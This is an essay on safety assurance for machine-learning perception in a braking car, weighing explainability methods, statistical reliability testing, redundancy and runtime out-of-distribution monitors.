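Five popular methods were then used to explain all the networks. On average, they gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of the rest of the picture, whichever networks they were applied to. Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for 45–67% of the variation in importance. Whether the network had learned the shortcut or had seen watermarks equally often on cats and dogs accounted for only 2–3%. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had large values, some methods gave the same watermark less importance than the same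 area without one.

The networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse on pictures with one, which partly explains this result. The watermark affected their scores, so a faithful map might well mark it. But the maps give almost no help to an engineer who wants to know which networks have learned the dangerous shortcut. This also changes how to read a well-known success from 2019, when a heat map for a network that recognised horses marked a photographer's watermark that turned out to be tied to the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, and it marked watermarks on every group of networks, including those that had never seen one.

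### Do heat maps warn of errors?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a sensible-looking heat map makes a particular answer more likely to be right. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 answers per network. For each heat map they calculated

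*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest fills)

which is 1 if the heat is spread evenly and higher if it concentrates on the chest. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms, so a warning sign would have been valuable.

The table gives results for one network. Each figure is the probability that a correct finding gets a higher value than a false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Confidence" is how far the network's own score was from its threshold.

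| Hospital | Heat on the chest (*E*) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from confidence measures at the training hospital and added *E* to it. They could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Adding *E* made the detector worse in Hanoi for the network in the table, because heat on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. Both networks' maps had passed the random-weights test.

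This is probably because a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the heat map highlights that spot too. In the car, a map centred on a pedestrian-shaped shadow would look as sensible as one centred on a real pedestrian.

A missed pedestrian is the worse error for the car, and the maps did slightly better on misses. For diseases that the networks missed, adding *E* improved error detection by up to 0.05, but only after refitting the detector with labelled X-rays from the new hospital. The study used one measure of each map and involved no doctors, so another measure or a skilled reader might extract more information from the maps.

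### Testing for human concepts

Claims about pixels are hard to use in a safety argument, so concept tests are designed to produce claims that an assessor can use, such as "the network relies on snow". The tester runs pictures with snow and random pictures through the network and records the signals at one layer. A program then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of signals. The direction across this boundary is called the concept activation vector for snow. The usual score, TCAV, is the share of bear pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "bear". A random direction would give a TCAV score of about 0.5.

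*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different samples of random pictures give different scores for the same network and concept. Using more pictures makes the vector more stable, but the score can still vary. The score for one concept can also partly reflect another, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes. If snowy pictures tend to be bright, the score for snow may partly measure sensitivity to brightness.

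A more serious mistake is to confuse the information in a network's internal signals with the information the network uses. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer network on photographs that did not show the edge of a microscope lens, so it had no chance to learn that edge as a shortcut for identifying melanoma. They then tested it on pictures with the lens edge pasted in, mostly onto melanomas. One common test, which checks whether a program can detect the lens edge from the network's internal signals, still assigned the edge up to 12% of the total importance. This figure rose with the edge's correlation with melanoma in the test pictures.

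Their method, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in the signals each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. It attributed less than 1% of that variation to the artefact. When they trained networks on data in which the artefact was increasingly common on melanomas, the share ICON attributed to it at the output rose from about zero to 43%. They were testing their own method against its rivals, and it made sizeable errors in simulations, but it separated networks with the defect from those without it.

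ICON also reports the share of the variation that the listed concepts don't explain. If that share were large for the braking car, the engineers would know that their list might be missing something, but not that the missing item was cartons.

### Features and circuits inside the network

Some researchers want to find the network's own concepts instead of testing for ones that people list. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so these researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the first network's internal signals as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope each direction matches one feature that the first network uses.

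Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial signals from 3,200 known directions so they could check how many of them the dictionaries recovered. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as happens in practice, all four designs they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the signals. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all common ones. This is bad for safety, because whatever a network does with large cartons would be among the rare ones.

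They then used real language networks to compare ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones, in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near random values. On an automated test of how interpretable the directions are, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. For editing the network's behaviour, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language networks themselves, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image networks, and often got similar scores for random and trained networks.

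Other researchers look for circuits, small sets of parts and connections that carry out one task. To test a circuit, they leave it intact, replace the signals on all other connections and compare the output with that of the whole network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. In most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the whole network's answer more often on new text. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the worse circuit got the better score in 13–24% of pairs.

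The choice of replacement signals greatly affects how often the score ranks the worse circuit higher. In one task, the network has to give a year later than a given one, and the better circuit is the one that succeeds more often. The worse of two hand-edited circuits scored higher in 4% of pairs when the replacements came from other texts, and in 53% when they were zeros. With zeros, the circuits wrongly ranked higher gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the alternatives. Geng and colleagues also found that restoring some of the network's original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors. So isolating a circuit changes how it works, and the test partly measures how well it still works when isolated. Their standard for the better circuit has a milder form of the same problem, because it also uses replaced signals.

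An assessor could ask for better evidence than a single score. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a checklist that includes testing on new data, comparing with random baselines, and checking whether repeating the search from other starting points gives the same circuit. Its own toy example fails the last check. These experiments on features and circuits all used language networks or artificial signals, so the numbers don't carry over to a pedestrian detector. A safety case that used such an analysis of a camera network would still have to show that the analysis does better than these did.

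### What people do with explanations

An explanation also has to help whoever reads it. For the braking car, the reader would be a developer looking for faults or an assessor deciding whether to accept the safety case. The driver has only about a second, which is too little time to use an explanation.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people saw a few of a network's answers and then had to predict its answers to new pictures. A control group received maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and contained no information about the network, and this group predicted worse than people who had no map. This is worrying because real heat maps in the watermark experiment also mostly followed what stood out.

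In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw the concepts behind a network's answers and could correct them were right 75% of the time. Experts who also got heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, but the study was small and the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). In a companion study with lay people, an accurate network helped most. Correcting the concepts improved results only when the network was inaccurate, and it could lead people to trust the network too much. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from working with a systematically biased network.

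### Does a safety case need explanations?

Most of this dispute has taken place in medicine. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reports a broad consensus that explainability is crucial to safe systems, but warns that heat maps and similar methods can mislead.

Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli treat explanations as supporting evidence in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022). Their example is a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator, and they conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) add that explainability and similar issues are meaningful for safety only when the argument links them to established practices, such as deriving requirements from hazards. An assessor may still give plausible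 explanations more weight than they deserve. Habli and colleagues' best reply is that the arguer must state in a safety case what each explanation is evidence for, so the assessor can challenge it. Explanations of the ventilator system are also easier to challenge than explanations based on pixels, because its inputs are medical measurements and a doctor can tell when one of them shouldn't matter.

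Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that explanations of individual decisions give false reassurance. The X-ray results support this claim very directly. A defender of explanations can answer that developers look at thousands of outputs, and that a pattern across them may be informative even if no single map is. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example of a defect for developers to find: a pneumonia network relied on hospital-specific marks in X-rays instead of signs of disease.

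Rudin draws a different conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matched a network exactly could replace the network, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. She therefore wants systems that people can read directly, and she argues that these are often just as accurate. The case is strong when the data are tables of measurements. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* also describes a system that did not account for the more aggressive care asthma patients usually get, and so learned that they had a lower risk of complications, a rule that a doctor would remove if able to read it.

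The case is weaker for pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network designed to make the influence of each patch of a picture readable, and its maps change a lot when the weights are randomised. But even if we know that a patch of coat raised the pedestrian score, we don't know what about the coat raised it, or whether a carton would do the same. Rudin's side can fairly reply that an exact account of which patches affected the score is still better than a doubtful one.

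Others think thorough validation can take the place of explanations. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) stresses that a system can have other desirable properties without being explainable, and that the benefits of explainability are unproven in practice. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), which describes a tool for detecting sepsis, questions the assumption that clinicians have the technical expertise to interrogate an explanation. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work.

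The X-ray study shows both the strength and the limit of this view. One network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. Testing at Stanford revealed this drop, which validation at the training hospital alone would have missed. The heat maps were little help. But a hospital can test a network on its own patients before using it, whereas the braking car drives on new streets every day. The National Academies accept that engineers have to rely on testing for such components, and include tests for misleading correlations. Explanations could help here, because someone has to suspect a correlation before they can test for it.

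### Finding a defect and failing to find one

Suppose the heat maps for the braking car often mark the zebra crossing instead of the person on it. The developers can paste the same people onto plain road and count how many the network misses. If it misses more of them, the developers have found a dangerous reliance on the background, whether or not the maps were faithful. That finding is a defeater for the safety case, a reason that undermines one of its claims. Rane and colleagues did something similar with a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans. Using ICON, they found signs that the network used the person's sex as a shortcut, and separate checks supported this.

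If the maps mark the person every time, the strength of this evidence depends on how well the method has distinguished networks with known defects from networks without them. Suppose one network in five relies on zebra crossings. If the method exposes 80% of such networks and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others, a clean result lowers the chance of the defect from 20% to about 5%. If the method marks the same things whether or not the network has the defect, the chance stays at 20%. These figures are invented, but developers could measure real ones by planting defects, as Clark and colleagues and Rane and colleagues did.

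That record would cover only the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant. The maps for the braking car might faithfully mark the head and shoulders in every test picture, as most people would expect. The network would then seem sensible to the developers, but it would still miss the man with the carton.

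## Statistical testing and the distribution it takes for granted

If the braking car meets enough pedestrians on ordinary streets, some will be carrying large cartons, even if no one thought of cartons beforehand. Testers can count the failures and use statistics to bound the failure rate.

A network always gives the same answer to the same picture, but we can still give it a failure probability because the pictures it receives from the street vary randomly. Its failure rate therefore describes the network and its surroundings together, and it can change when only the surroundings do.

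### The failure-free rule

Suppose the car fails in each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

When this is below 5%, a car that bad would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A tester who sees no failures can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* above

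ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

So 3,000 crossings without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. The rule also works for distances. To show that the car has fewer than one collision per 3.85 million km, testers need 3.85 × 2.996 ≈ 11.5 million km without a collision. (Burton and his co-authors print 11.6 million, probably because they rounded the multiplier to 3.) A thousand cars that each drive 50 km a day would take nearly eight months to cover that distance.

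Deaths are much rarer than collisions. According to RAND, an American research organisation, US drivers in 2013 had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule, a fleet needs to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury and 275 million without a death to show that it matches those rates. Google's test fleet, which had 55 cars when RAND wrote, would have needed about four months of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour to cover the first distance and 23 years to cover the second. If one person died during the test, the distance needed for the death rate would rise to 435 million miles, and with ten deaths it would be 1.56 billion.

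Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still. Let *N* be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the test distance. A fleet that is 20% safer causes 0.8*N* on average, give or take about √(0.8*N*). For 95% confidence, the difference has to be at least 1.645 times this random variation:

0.2*N* ≥ 1.645 · √(0.8*N*)

This gives *N* ≥ 54, or about 5 billion miles, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes from RAND. It also quotes 5 billion miles from Volvo for a 50% improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It objects that all three estimates assume a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly affects RAND's figure, because the safer fleet would still have about 43 deaths, but it matters for a fleet that has had two or three deaths.

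Software researchers had met the same obstacle by 1993. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the very low failure rates such software needs. For one failure in a billion hours, a common target in aviation, the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that after *t* hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is only about even.

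### Evidence from before the test

Other evidence can shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues want to combine operational testing rigorously with evidence from design and verification. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the car has exactly the target rate of one collision per 3.85 million km, and thinks that otherwise its rate is three times as high. The car then drives 3.85 million km without a collision, a third of the distance required by the failure-free rule. The chance of this is 37% at the target rate and 5% at the higher rate, so by Bayes' rule the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target rises from 90% to 98.5%.

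If the assessor's alternative was a car only 10% worse than the target, the same clean run would raise the confidence to just 91%. The result depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. For conventional software, reviews and proofs can justify such beliefs. Zhao and colleagues point out that machine learning rules out most of the established methods, and conclude that operational testing matters even more. Losing those methods also leaves less prior evidence to shorten the test.

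### What counts as a trial

The car's camera takes about 2.6 million pictures a day, but these aren't independent trials, because misses persist from one picture to the next. Counting each whole encounter with a different pedestrian as one trial comes closer to what the rule assumes.

The car also has to stay the same. If the developers retrain the network, the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old one, and the developers have to argue that the results still apply. A fatal crash will usually prompt such a change, so the data become out of date just when they contain a failure. And somebody has to notice each failure. If the network misses a pedestrian who steps back before the car arrives, an observer who only counts collisions will record a success.

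### Rain in the test and rain on the road

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. In the earlier rain example, the network missed 2% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% otherwise. Its overall miss rate depends on how often it rains:

| Share of encounters in rain | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.48% |
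| 50% | 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 0.1% = 1.05% |

The same network is about two and a half times as likely to miss a pedestrian in the city with 20% rain as in the one with 5%. Even a large, properly run test in the drier city could give the wrong figure for the wetter one.

Burton wants test inputs that represent the input space and can also reveal failures, and says that testing edge cases helps. These two aims can conflict. A test with half its encounters in rain is good at revealing failures, but its 1.05% miss rate is far above the rate to expect in either city. The testers can solve this by counting misses in rainy and dry encounters separately. If they see 100 misses in 5,000 rainy encounters and 5 in 5,000 dry ones, they can weight the two rates to match any city's weather. This works only if they know that rain affects the miss rate and how often it rains in that city.

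*CUBICS* does this for a detector trained on a large collection of street scenes. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall (the share of real cases that a network finds) of 65%. Its recall was also 65% on clear days, and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people. With so few cases, the true recall in those conditions could be between about 8% and 45%. These 22 people are less than a thousandth of the total, so the overall recall would be about 65% whether the detector had found all of them or none.

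*CUBICS* then recombines the separate results, adding uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. The overall recall stays at 65%, but the measure of uncertainty is 21 times as large as with the pooled count. The 24,650 people therefore give no more certainty than about 1,150 would in a simple test. This added uncertainty may be too cautious for some purposes. If future pedestrians come independently from the same mix of situations, the pooled count is a fair sample of that mix, however much recall varies within it. The extra uncertainty makes more sense if the mix might change.

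### A reliability model built from small cells

Two kinds of weather are a very coarse division. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space into small cells and apply the same sum:

*λ* = Σᵢ *Op*ᵢ · *λ*ᵢ

*Op*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The method uses cells smaller than the shortest distance between any two recorded examples with different labels, so that each cell should have a single right answer. It estimates the operational profile by placing a small bump of probability around each recorded example and adding up the bumps. It then generates random inputs within each cell and counts the network's errors. This adds evidence about robustness because it tests the network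 on inputs around the recorded examples, as well as on the examples themselves, which are all that an ordinary test checks.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two coordinates, dividing the space into 62,500 cells. The network got 1.80% of the ordinary test points wrong, but the model's estimate of its failure rate was 0.49%. On another dataset with sparser training data, the figures were 8.0% and 0.83%. They attribute the gap to the networks' robustness, but it could have a less reassuring cause. If a cell contains no recorded example, they take the network's own majority answer as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is counted as making no errors there. If the test points come from the operational profile, the ordinary error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and an assessor would want to know why the model's figure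 is so much lower before relying on it.

The paper's upper confidence limit also needs checking. The paper gives 0.4899% for the first dataset, but its formula gives about 0.88% with the reported variance. The column labelled as variance may contain standard deviations.

Pictures have too many cells to check one by one, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile from the compressed data and test a random selection of cells. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects in a tank, and to a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Training the underwater vehicle's detector to resist adversarial examples improved its estimated reliability. The same kind of training cut a standard accuracy score for the robot from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that so large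 a loss can make a network less reliable overall. The method therefore seems useful for comparing versions of a network. Engineers would have to compare the absolute figures with failures counted in later operation before trusting them.

The model also assumes that the recorded data represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that they often don't, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of each kind of object. They suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge, or updating the profile as the system operates. They doubt that any existing model is as rigorous with weaker assumptions. But if none of the recorded pictures resembles the man with the carton, the model gives his cell almost no weight, whatever the network does there.

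### Conditions that nobody has seen

A statistical estimate can at least say how common such unseen conditions are. Suppose testers sort 10,000 independent encounters into types, such as "adult with umbrella" or "child on scooter", and find that 40 of the encounters belong to types that occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is

*N*₁/*N* = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

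where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *N* the number of encounters. To see why, take one encounter out of the record and ask whether its type appears among the rest. It doesn't if that type occurred only once, so 40 of the 10,000 encounters would have been surprises. The next encounter should be a surprise about as often.

This is a large figure for the braking car. If the network missed everyone in unseen conditions, its miss rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, twice the 0.195% from known conditions in the drier city. The estimate doesn't measure whether the network would miss them.

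The estimate also depends on how the testers define the types. If they distinguish people by the colour of their umbrellas, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. If they ignore what people are carrying, the man with the carton is just another adult and can't count as a surprise when he appears. The encounters must be independent too. A scooter that crosses the camera's view for ten seconds appears in 300 pictures, so a tester who counts pictures will record its type 300 times instead of once, and the estimate will be too low. The street also has to stay the same, because the estimate covers rare things that are already there but not a new kind of vehicle that goes on sale next year.

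### Discounting a test result

An assessor may also doubt the test data without knowing what is wrong with them. Subjective logic, which *CUBICS* also uses, puts a number on such doubts. From *r* successes and *s* failures, it calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

If the assessor trusts the test only to a degree *t*, they multiply belief and disbelief by *t* and assign the remainder to uncertainty. The expected success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, *b* + *u*/2.

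*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) includes the example of a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction-site signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small number of signs gives a lower bound of 95.6%. Allowing also for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its success rate, lowers the bound to 94%. If the test data covered only 90% of the combinations of conditions in the specification, the bound would fall to 70%. Herd and Burton describe these as limits of 95% intervals, but the standard formula gives them for 99% intervals. For 95% intervals, the first two bounds would be 96.2% and 95.0%.

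Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to evaluate whether a network meets its safety requirements. Suppose the requirement is a recall of at least 98%, and the network fails 200 out of 40,000 tests, giving a measured recall of 99.5%. If the assessor's trust in the tests is 98.5%, the expected recall drops to 98.76%, which is still above 98%. But the lower end of the 95% interval is now about 96.3%, so the tests are no longer enough to show that the network meets the requirement.

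The small discount has such a large effect because it leaves an uncertainty of about 0.015, the same as an undiscounted test of about 131 cases would leave. With the discount, even a million tests would count for only about 131. Some such limit is reasonable, since more pictures from a doubtful source don't remove the doubt. But its exact value depends on conventions such as the 2 in the formulas, and the 98.5% may be little more than a guess. Herd and Burton call for further study of how well such results capture the true statistical uncertainty.

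### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from one to the other. The braking car should stop with 4 metres to spare. Testers can measure how much of this margin each stop uses up and look only at the stops that use more than, say, 2 metres. For a wide range of distributions, the amount *y* by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

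P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. The larger *ξ* is, the more likely very large values are. When *ξ* is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 stops use more than 2 metres of the margin, by 0.3 metres on average, and none ends in a collision. The failure-free rule only shows that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 stops end in one. A collision needs an excess of 2 metres, and the formula gives its probability for different shapes:

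| Shape *ξ* | Chance of a collision per stop |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0 | about 1 in 79,000 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 13,500 |

All three are well below the failure-free bound, but the highest is about 80 times the lowest. A hundred near misses determine *ξ* only to within about ±0.2, which might not be enough to tell which row is right.

The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for brakes, because the margin shrinks as the road gets more slippery. It is much less plausible for the network, because if it never detects the man with the carton, the car doesn't brake for him at all. This failure can't be predicted from the car's earlier stops for other pedestrians.

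### Two votes out of three

Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing. In a two-out-of-three design, such as BMW's, the system goes with the majority of three channels. The channels might use a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, for example. If each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least two fail together with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 1/1,000 this is about 3 in a million. Testing the whole system to that level takes a million encounters without a failure, but testing each channel to 1 in 1,000 takes only 3,000.

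Weather alone can make this calculation wrong. Suppose each channel fails in 2% of encounters in rain and 0.1% otherwise, with 5% of encounters in rain. Putting the average rate of 0.195% into the formula gives 11 majority failures per million encounters. Calculating separately for each kind of weather gives 62, even if the channels fail independently within each kind. Most of these failures happen in the rain, when all three channels are more likely to fail.

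Some causes may also make all three channels fail at once, such as a mistake in labels that all of them learned from. If a share *β* of each channel's failures comes from such causes, the probability of a majority failure is about *βp* + 3(1 − *β*)²*p*². For *p* = 1/1,000:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Majority failures per million encounters | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
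| 0 | 3 | 333-fold |
| 0.1% | 4 | 250-fold |
| 1% | 13 | 77-fold |
| 10% | 102 | 10-fold |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, making the channels' other failures rarer hardly helps. To show that common failures occur in fewer than 1 in a million encounters, testers would need 3 million encounters in which the three channels never failed together, which is more than they would need to test the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several independently written programs side by side. They argued that experiments can't confirm, at the failure rates that matter, that the programs fail independently.

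### Does representative testing need a model?

Some would say that enough representative testing makes a model of the surroundings unnecessary, and their best argument is random sampling. If testers pick streets and times at random from all those where the car will drive, every kind of pedestrian turns up about as often as in real use, including kinds that nobody has listed. The failure-free rule then holds whatever features of the picture the network relies on. Pollsters likewise use random samples without needing a theory of why people vote as they do.

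The reply is that calling a test sample "representative" already presupposes a model of the context, and Burton concedes that nobody has a perfect one for driving. Random sampling partly avoids this objection, because testers can draw from a distribution without describing it. But they can only sample today's streets. To apply the results to next year's streets, they have to claim that nothing important will have changed, and that claim is itself a context model, however brief.

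Burton and Herd use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes and decisions where they know only what the outcomes could be. They want safety assurance to let people make more decisions of the first kind. Random sampling does this for a fixed population of streets without a causal model.

Statistical testing can still work if conditions change by a limited amount. If no condition is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the test. When rain goes from 5% of encounters to 20%, *k* is 4, so a miss rate of 0.195% can rise to at most 0.78%. The true figure is 0.48%. The testers don't need to know that rain causes misses, but they need a limit on how much the surroundings can change. If electric scooters appear that weren't on the streets during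 the test, no value of *k* is large enough, so the test can't limit the failure rate in this way.

Testing without a detailed model is well justified when the safety target is moderate, the network stays the same and the streets change slowly. A shuttle bus on a fixed route might meet all these conditions, and large driverless fleets already cover enough distance to measure their ordinary collision rates. A new car that should almost never kill anyone can't be driven far enough before release to show that it meets that target. Its developers need reasons to believe that results from one set of streets apply to another, and a way to notice when those reasons stop being true.

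## Detecting at run time that an assumption has failed

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and triggers a safe reaction when an assumption fails or the system crosses a limit. The safety argument for the braking car assumes a dry road, so without a monitor its developers would have to ensure that nobody ever drives it in the rain. With a monitor, they only have to show that the car detects rain soon enough and responds safely, for example by slowing down.

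A monitor can be conventional software even when the component it checks is a neural network. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, cite a standard for unmanned aircraft that endorses this approach, in which conventional software overrides the autonomous functions when it detects a possible safety violation.

### Rain, strange pictures and unsafe plans

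The simplest monitors compare measurements with the ODD. A speedometer, a light sensor and a rain sensor can check most of the conditions on the braking car's list. Grip is harder to check because the car can measure it only when the wheels slip. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that limits on the whole system don't always match limits on its input data. A street under a railway bridge at noon counts as daylight, but the picture may be as dark as one taken at dusk.

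All these readings would be normal on the dry, bright day when the man steps off the kerb with his carton. A monitor of stated conditions can check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

A monitor can compare each new picture with the training pictures and raise an alarm if the new one is too different, or out-of-distribution (OOD). This is attractive when the possible inputs can't all be listed, because nobody has to think of cartons, for example, in advance. But the monitor usually depends on the same camera as the network, and often on the network's own internal signals.

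A monitor can also check the planned action, whatever the reasons behind it. For the braking car, the monitor might apply the brakes as soon as the nearest obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, about 21 metres at 50 km/h. It doesn't have to recognise the obstacle, so if a laser scanner detected the carton, the car would brake even if the network had missed the man behind it. The monitor would also need some way to ignore a drifting plastic bag.

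Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors, with their own sensors, for checking that the system is within its operational design domain (ODD) and for last-second protection. But a monitor without access to the system's plan can do harm. In their example, a car moves over to leave room for a cyclist, and a lane-keeping function steers it back towards the cyclist. For overall assurance they prefer a monitor that examines the plan several steps ahead, which requires much more complete information about the surroundings.

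### How a detector measures unfamiliarity

Dario and colleagues list more than a dozen OOD detectors. The oldest approach they mention uses the network's confidence. A network that sorts pictures into classes turns its final scores *f*ₖ into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*f*ⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm if the largest probability is too low. Suppose a network has two classes, "pedestrian" and "background". Scores of 10 and 5 for one picture give "pedestrian" a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 5 and 0 for another, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy detector uses log Σⱼ e^(*f*ⱼ), which is about 10 for the first picture and 5 for the second, so it can raise an alarm when all the scores are unusually low.

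Other detectors look at the signals inside the network. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's signals are from their training averages, relative to how much they normally vary. If the signals vary independently, its square is

Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)² / *σ*ⱼ²

where *z*ⱼ is a signal, *μ*ⱼ its average and *σ*ⱼ its standard deviation. A deviation of 4 adds 16 to the sum for a signal with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.64 for one with a standard deviation of 5. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the most similar training pictures, and a box monitor records the range of each signal in training and raises an alarm when a signal leaves it.

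An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary street pictures, it usually rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning. Jha and colleagues consider such methods prudent but note that changing a few pixels can often defeat them and that the methods don't contribute greatly to assurance.

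Most of these detectors were designed for networks that classify whole pictures, and Dario and colleagues found very few for networks that find objects within a picture. A picture of the man with the carton is almost entirely an ordinary street. A monitor that scores only the objects the network reports cannot score him if the network misses him.

### Benchmark scores

*LARAD* (2026) presents a detector of strange objects on roads. On the RoadAnomaly benchmark, its AUROC is 99.14%, which is the probability that it gives a random anomalous pixel a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, it also flags 3.96% of ordinary ones. On Fishyscapes Static, a benchmark of street photographs with strange objects pasted in, it flags 0.04% of ordinary pixels at the same detection rate.

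These scores are excellent, but the false-alarm rates on the two benchmarks differ by a factor of 99. The rates are also per pixel, so they don't measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in traffic. Even 0.04% of a one-megapixel image is about 400 pixels, and whether those would make a car brake depends on how the monitor groups them.

A car has to use one threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, found that three detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, had useful AUROC scores for some kinds of anomaly but poor false-alarm rates overall. AUROC was still a good guide to which detector to pick, because the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly.

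FPR95, the usual abbreviation for the false-alarm figure, can also mean the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses it this way. At that setting, the detector raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs by definition, even if its FPR95 is a perfect zero.

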